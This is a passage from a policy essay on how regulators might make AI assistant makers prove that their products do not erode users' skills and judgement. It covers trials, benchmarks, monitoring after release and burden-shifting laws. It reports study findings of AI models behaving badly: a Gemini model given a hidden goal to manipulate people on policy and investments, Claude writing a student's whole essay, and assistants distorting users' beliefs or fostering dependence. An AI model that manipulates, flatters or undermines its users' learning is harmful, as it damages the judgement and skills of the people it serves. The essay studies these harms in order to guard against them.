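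Medicine offers a third option. During the Covid pandemic, Britain's RECOVERY trial tested one treatment after another against shared groups of patients who received the usual care. A regulator could maintain a group of people who don't use AI assistants and add a new group for each major version. OpenAI seems to see the need for research that outlasts a single model. According to SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*, the company's new research programme will continue across releases and combine long causal studies with shorter ones that give earlier signals.

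### Can a quick test stand in for a year?

Companies would much prefer a test that takes an afternoon. The most ambitious so far is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026). One AI model plays a user, such as a student with a deadline, and presses the model being tested for up to six turns. A third model then judges whether the tested model did something helpful or harmful. The researchers ran 48,540 such conversations, testing ten models on 809 measures of behaviour.

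The models did worst in conversations about learning and skill. They showed the desired behaviour, such as guiding a student's reasoning, in 46% of these conversations, and avoided the undesired behaviour, such as doing the student's work, in only 16%. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 first asked for the student's own ideas but then wrote the whole essay.

These figures don't measure how often assistants do this in ordinary use, because the simulated user was trying to make them fail. The models were also tested without the study modes that some products offer. On the four measures that several experts rated, the judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83% of cases. The experts agreed least with one another about step-by-step support for learners, one of the behaviours that matter most here.

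Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that they measure AI behaviour rather than its effects on people, and that short simulations cannot capture the erosion of skills. For Wren, the benchmark could still show whether an update had made the assistant more willing to write essays. Its scores could replace a trial only if they predicted what happens to users.

Google DeepMind has tested such a link for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies in which 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some read cards with one-sided arguments. Others talked to a Gemini model that had a hidden goal of persuading them and, in some cases, explicit instructions to manipulate.

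In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies with those instructions and 8.8% without them. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how often people changed their views or acted on them. That alone doesn't prove that manipulation made no difference, just as the result on skipping doesn't prove that GPT-5 leaves persistence intact. But people changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged other groups. Results also varied between topics, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. Counting manipulative replies would therefore have been a poor way to estimate the effect on people.

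Medicine has a well-known example of a plausible substitute measure that failed. Doctors used to give certain drugs to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. In a trial reported by Debra Echt and colleagues in 1991, two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats as intended, but 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

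Researchers have better reason to trust a measure of how often an assistant gives full answers, because the randomized Turkish trial linked full answers to lower exam scores. They could check the measure by randomly assigning people to five versions of Wren that differ in how readily they give full answers, then testing everyone after six months. If the people using the readiest versions lost the most skill, this quick measure could reasonably support small updates between trials.

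Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measuring people directly instead. Their "Human Cognitive Drift Rate" is the change in a person's unaided score between two tests, divided by the time between them:

drift = (later score − earlier score) / time.

The paper counts a system as sustainable if the drift is zero or positive. It tests the measure only in a computer simulation, and the rule has a serious flaw for anyone who is still learning. A 15-year-old who would have gained 0.2 SD in reading over a year but gains only 0.1 SD with an assistant has positive drift, although she has lost half a year's progress. Adults can also improve by getting used to the test. The measure is therefore useful only alongside a comparison group that takes the same tests.

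### What companies measure now

OpenAI's Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, announced in March 2026, comes closest to measuring cognitive safety. OpenAI developed it with Estonia's University of Tartu and a Stanford research group. Software finds the moments in students' conversations with ChatGPT when they are learning, grades how well the assistant taught, and follows the same students over time. Students also take outside tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after the period of use. OpenAI says the suite can track persistence and recall too.

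The company is validating the suite with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. If it randomized that many students individually and gave half of them ChatGPT, it could rule out an average loss of about 0.05 SD. The announcement mentions a randomized trial but omits the comparison group and the size of loss that would count as a failure. In March, Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* noted that OpenAI had published no long-term results.

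Much of the suite relies on conversations with ChatGPT, so it may miss what happens elsewhere. A student who works through a problem on paper may look less persistent than one who keeps asking ChatGPT about it. The suite also covers only students. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses suspicion of a company that devises a new measure for its own product after mixed results. That suspicion is fair for the grades OpenAI's software assigns, but less fair for the outside tests if OpenAI commits to publishing those scores whatever they show.

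Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. In some conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users and told them how long to wait before sending them. The most common severe problem was severe potential to distort beliefs, which occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms more favourably than average, which is another reason not to use satisfaction as evidence of safety.

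This is valuable evidence from real use about judgement and independence of belief. But Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations, so they usually could not see what people did afterwards. They also deliberately left out most loss of skill, counting it only if the person needs the skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. A pupil who has Claude write every essay might therefore never appear in the results.

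The safety documents that accompany new models mostly score the models' replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test, graded by another AI model, of whether ChatGPT avoids encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the score rose from 51% to 98%. Some of that rise may come from OpenAI building the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly. An equally flawed new model would have scored better because it would have made some of its mistakes in other conversations.

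GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on the under-18 version of this test. OpenAI warns that the test's difficult cases do not show how often problems occur in normal use. They also do not show whether teenagers who use Astra become more dependent on it. Anthropic's tests of how Claude responds to people at risk of suicide and whether it flatters users have the same limit.

### Monitoring after release

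Once Wren is on sale, its maker could invite a random sample of users every three months to take a test without using it. The maker should pay them enough that busy or discouraged users take part too. Scores from users alone are hard to interpret, because a drop might come from a harder test or a change in who signed up.

A holdout group solves much of this problem. Technology companies often withhold a new feature from a small random group of users to measure its effect. Wren's maker could ask users for consent, then keep a random 50,000 of those who agree on a hint-first version for a year. That is one user in 1,000, and enough to test each quarter. If the other users' unaided scores fall behind the holdout group's, the full-answer version is the likely cause. This comparison would miss any harm that both versions cause, so the maker would still need to test some people who use no assistant.

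The maker should also write down in advance what result will make it act, because otherwise it can always wait for one more quarter of data. But if it tests a harmless product for harm every quarter for three years, and each test has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%.

A first bad result could therefore trigger a larger test within weeks, and the product would change only if that test also had a bad result. In most cases, Wren could start giving hints first, which would disrupt users much less than withdrawing it.

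Even a good monitoring system will miss small breaches for a long time. With 2,100 people in each group, a quarterly test has a 90% chance of showing that a loss of 0.2 SD exceeds the 0.1 SD limit, but only about a 10% chance if the true loss is 0.12 SD. Wren's maker promised to discover any breach within six months. With groups of this size it could keep that promise only for large breaches, so it would have to test far more people or promise less.

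In large drug trials, an independent committee usually sees the results before the company does and can recommend stopping the trial. Wren's monitoring needs a similar committee with the power to order the switch to hints, because the switch would cost the maker money.

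## Can the burden be divided or made to move with the evidence?

Wren's maker is unlikely to give outsiders the power to change its product unless a law requires or rewards doing so. Such a law can require the company to prove some things and critics to prove others, and can shift the burden when new results come in. This is a middle option between requiring premarket approval and leaving critics to prove everything.

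### Approval for new companions, recall for old ones

The law professor Gaia Bernstein makes a detailed proposal of this kind in the Brookings paper on companion chatbots. Before launching a new companion, a company would have to show that it has guardrails, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Bernstein considers the power to recall companions more urgent, because many are already on sale. An agency could take a harmful companion off the market, and the company would have to prove it safe before selling it again.

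Medical device law depends on what a company intends its product to do, which is how OpenAI avoids it. Bernstein would look at the product's effect on health instead. She expects agencies to order few recalls, because carmakers and device makers usually recall products voluntarily when they know a regulator could force them to. Software also makes recalls easier, since carmakers already repair some defects by remote update and a chatbot company could switch off a harmful feature the same way.

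She argues that proposed bans on companions for minors are really recalls. Her main example is the GUARD Act, which came out of committee in May (U.S. Senate, 2026). But a recall ends when the maker fixes the defect. If a law forbids companionship itself, a company can return to the market only by removing the companionship, even if a good trial shows that its product helps lonely teenagers. For that company, the law is a ban, and it would work as a recall only if such a trial could reopen the market.

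Premarket approval may also be too slow. Brookings' *Why AI companies need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), an earlier version of Bernstein's argument, says medical devices take about seven years to reach the market, while an AI model can be out of date within months. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, recommends that the FDA regulate medical AI less through approval and more through monitoring after sale. Until good rules exist, she would let lawsuits reveal risks, as they could when energy companies began fracking and nobody knew how it would affect groundwater. But the owner of a polluted well has a better chance of noticing the harm than someone whose judgement is slowly getting worse.

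Bernstein responds to complaints about the cost of monitoring by saying that companies already collect the data. Companies do record hours of use, but they would have to start testing what users can do unaided.

Most of her evidence concerns suicide, emotional dependence and loneliness, so it applies only partly to everyday assistants. Pupils can lose writing practice without feeling attached to the program that writes their essays. The evidence on flattery applies better, because any assistant can flatter someone who asks for advice. Users would also lose more from the withdrawal of a general assistant than of a companion, which raises the break-even probability of harm. A recall that replaced full answers with hints would therefore be easier to justify than one that removed the whole product.

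### A duty to study

Under the mildest alternative, the company must run and publish a trial, but the regulator still bears the burden of persuasion and must prove that the product is unacceptable. ITIF opposes most of the chatbot rules now under discussion but supports more publicly funded research. It cites a bill that would have the National Science Foundation study how chatbots affect children's social development.

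A company could meet this duty with a trial too small to find anything, so the law would have to set the margin and the number of participants. The regulator could also ignore a bad result. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, recommends reviewing chatbot laws after they take effect. A law could schedule that review for soon after the first trials end, and legislators would then have to decide whether to move the burden of persuasion too.

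### Larger duties for larger products

Another option is to require more evidence as a product gains users. China does this for AI companions. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must assess safety before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that it has done so. The assessment covers safeguards and time spent, among other things, but the rules don't require a comparison with people who don't use the service. The maximum fine is only about $30,000, though the authorities can also order a provider to stop.

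For an everyday assistant, the required precision could rise with the number of users. At one million users, the maker might have to rule out a loss of 0.2 standard deviations. If the assistant is harmless, a study to do this would need about 525 people per group and, at $1,000 per participant, would cost about $1 per user. At 50 million users, the maker might have to rule out a loss of 0.1 standard deviations, which would need 2,100 people per group and cost about eight cents per user.

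However, a product can gain users faster than researchers can study it. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, so a year-long trial that began at one million users would have produced results far too late. The law would have to start the trial at launch or cap the number of users until the trial ended. A company might also try to avoid the thresholds by selling one assistant under several names, unless the regulator combined the user counts.

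### Letting a bad result move the burden

Under a rebuttable presumption, the maker can sell its product without first proving that it is safe. If independent researchers find a cognitive loss of a stated size, the law presumes that the product is harmful, and the maker must disprove this or restrict the product.

According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the European Commission asked for views on a related idea in consumer law, reversing the burden of proof where consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty getting the information to prove a company's wrongdoing. The DSA Observatory (2026) favours a reversal because the design of a digital service can hide unfair practices. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, objects that companies would respond with "defensive over-compliance", for example by removing useful features.

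That objection is strong if any study can trigger the presumption. Suppose 40 teams test a harmless assistant in a year, and each has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a loss. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If the law counts only trials that the regulator has approved in advance, and there are two a year, the chance falls to about 5%.

The presumption could also fail if nobody pays for a trial that might trigger it, or if the company refuses researchers access. The law could treat such a refusal as a trigger too.

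### Safe harbours and levies

A law could instead reward evidence by protecting a company from some legal claims, such as those for punitive damages, if it published a safety case and passed an independent audit. The company would have to prove its case to the auditor. An injured user would then have to show that the company had broken the conditions or that the protection didn't cover her injury. Utah already offers a limited version of this for mental-health chatbots, with testing as one condition of a legal defence.

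A weak audit could protect a harmful product and block the lawsuits that might have exposed it. The protection should therefore cover only the harms, users and versions that the company studied, and it should end if the company hid a result. For example, a safety case about pupils' writing would not affect a claim over a psychotic breakdown.

Some companies will not volunteer to run trials, and others will design them to suit themselves. A levy would let a public body run the trials instead. In 2005 Italy's medicines agency began funding independent drug research from a 5% charge on what companies spent promoting drugs to doctors. A levy of five cents a year for each of a billion assistant users would raise $50 million, nearly enough for two trial programmes like Wren's. The public body would take over the burden of production, but a separate rule would have to determine who loses if the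 results are unclear. Companies would still have to give the researchers access, and the body might spend the money on whichever issues concerned politicians that year.

### One feature at a time

Many uses of an assistant need no trial, so a law could put the burden on particular features. The European Commission proposed something close to this in September. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, its KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the American bill of that name, would make technology companies prove that their services are safe by design. Roeingh (2026) reports in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the proposal covers general chatbots as well as AI companions if minors can use them. Providers would have to assess risks before deployment and avoid features "likely to create emotional dependencies".

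The proposal would also stop a chatbot from reusing what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Roeingh explains that the exception matters because a chatbot that can't use last night's conversation with a child about suicide may miss the danger today. The restriction could also make a chatbot a worse tutor, since it couldn't track which mistakes a pupil keeps making.

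The Commission then published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, report that these two proposals are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative text of EU legislation. The concepts of emotional dependence and addiction do not cover a pupil who calmly copies an essay twice a week. China's companion rules expressly exclude learning tools and work assistants.

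A rule aimed at cognitive safety would cover features that give answers. A company could offer pupils hints without proving anything, but it would need to run a trial before letting its product write whole essays for pupil accounts. The rule would be hard to enforce in borderline cases, because a pupil who asks for ten hints in a row may end up with the essay anyway. Features that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined.

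### Why children might need a stricter rule

The case for a stricter burden is strongest for children. They can't fall back on skills they never learned, and the worst results so far come from pupils who appear to have outsourced their homework. The argument that adults may choose their own risks also applies less to children. *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026) points out that toys must already meet rigorous safety standards, and that lawsuits help only after a child has been harmed.

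But a stricter rule for children requires companies to know who is a child. ITIF cites a face-scanning service with a 99.3% success rate for 13- to 17-year-olds. If a tenth of Wren's 50 million users were pupils, the scan would miss about 35,000 of them. If it also mistook 2% of the adults for children, 900,000 adults would have to prove their age, and some of them have no government ID. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, thinks American legislatures may require age checks, while ITIF expects free-speech challenges to bans that depend on them.

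ITIF would rather let parents mark a device once as belonging to a child, so that apps receive a signal that the user is a child without collecting identity documents. This is cheaper and more private, but it doesn't identify a child who borrows a parent's laptop.

Excluding children may also be cheaper for a company than proving its assistant safe for them. Pupils would lose the benefits, including gains like those in Sierra Leone, while richer families could hire a human tutor instead. A stricter law should therefore let schools use unproven assistants in supervised trials. Otherwise, nobody could collect the evidence the law requires.

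### An adverse result in month nine

Suppose a company launches an assistant called Tern, which gives full answers to everyone. It has one million users by month three and, if nothing limits its growth, 30 million by month nine. A tenth of its users are pupils. A six-month trial with 1,500 pupils in each group starts in month three and finds that pupils with Tern write 0.12 SD worse unaided, with a 95% range from 0.05 to 0.19. The legal limit is 0.1 SD.

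| | Duty to study | Staged release | Rebuttable presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | The maker registers a trial | The maker passes tests of Tern's behaviour | The maker agrees to give researchers access |
| Month three | The maker starts the trial | The maker starts the trial and may not exceed ten million users | Researchers start the trial with money from a levy |
| Month nine | The maker publishes the result and keeps selling | The cap stays until a trial rules out a loss of 0.1 SD | The maker must switch pupils to hints within a month |
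| Afterwards | The regulator can sue | The maker can redesign Tern and try again | The maker can restore full answers if it disproves the harm |

The trial shows that Tern causes some loss, but does not show with 95% confidence that the loss exceeds the limit. Under the duty to study, the regulator would have to rely on the civil standard. She might win, because the chance that the loss is above 0.1 SD is about 71%, but the case could take years, and three million pupils would go on using Tern as before while it ran.

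Staged release would have limited the number of pupils using Tern to one million, but it would also have made 20 million people wait, mostly adults about whom the trial found nothing. The presumption would have let them all use Tern, with changes only for pupils, but three million pupils would have used the full-answer version before anyone acted.

The presumption would also give the maker a reason to improve Tern. If the true loss is 0.06 SD, a trial needs about 13,000 pupils per group to have a 90% chance of showing that the loss is below 0.1 SD. If a hint-first version causes no loss, 2,100 per group are enough. Redesigning Tern would probably cost less than proving that the current version's loss is below 0.1 SD.

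### Who can afford the proof?

Costly proof favours large companies, which can spread the cost of a trial over many more users than a start-up can. Nonnecke replies that a duty of reasonable care requires less of a small company than of a large one. That flexibility helps, though a start-up may need expensive lawyers to learn what a court would consider reasonable.

European law often exempts small companies instead. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, notes that micro and small firms are already exempt from the main duty to protect minors on online platforms, and the KIDS Act would not require them to monitor after deployment. But a firm with 40 employees can run an assistant for millions of people, so the number of users is a better basis for an exemption. Start-ups that build on the same underlying model could also share a trial if their products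 give pupils the same kind of help.

Having no rule distorts competition too. Bernstein argues that a company that makes its chatbot less flattering or absorbing will lose users to rivals, so only a common rule can let companies make their products safer without being put at a disadvantage. ITIF accepts that people prefer flattering assistants, but considers this a reason not to regulate the assistants. Its argument would be stronger if users could see what the flattery did to their judgement. Nonnecke mentions the American five-star crash ratings, which led carmakers to compete on safety. Standard trials with published results could similarly let parents compare assistants.

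### Models without a seller, and sellers abroad

Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. Its developer can't recall the copies, count the users or make sure a study mode stays on. The developer therefore couldn't meet a duty to monitor users, and a strict version of that duty could end open releases without making existing copies safer.

The burden could fall instead on whoever offers the model to the public as a service. That company decides whether pupils get hints or finished essays, and it can keep records. The Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) recommend separate duties for direct and indirect providers of companion services in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. For assistants, the developer might only have to publish tests of how the model behaves, while a service with many users would need the trial. Nobody would bear the burden for a teenager who runs a model on her own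 computer, but a levy could pay for research on the most popular models used this way.

Foreign services raise a similar problem. Bernstein would have Apple and Google remove non-compliant companions from their American app stores, and she notes that the United States has used payment companies to restrict online gambling. These measures would stop many casual users but do little about a free website, which needs neither an app store nor a payment.

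A company may also decide that a small market isn't worth a trial. If New Zealand alone demanded Wren's $27 million programme, the cost would be about $5 per resident, and the maker might leave. Several countries could agree to accept the same trial, which would include participants from each because people in different countries may use an assistant differently.
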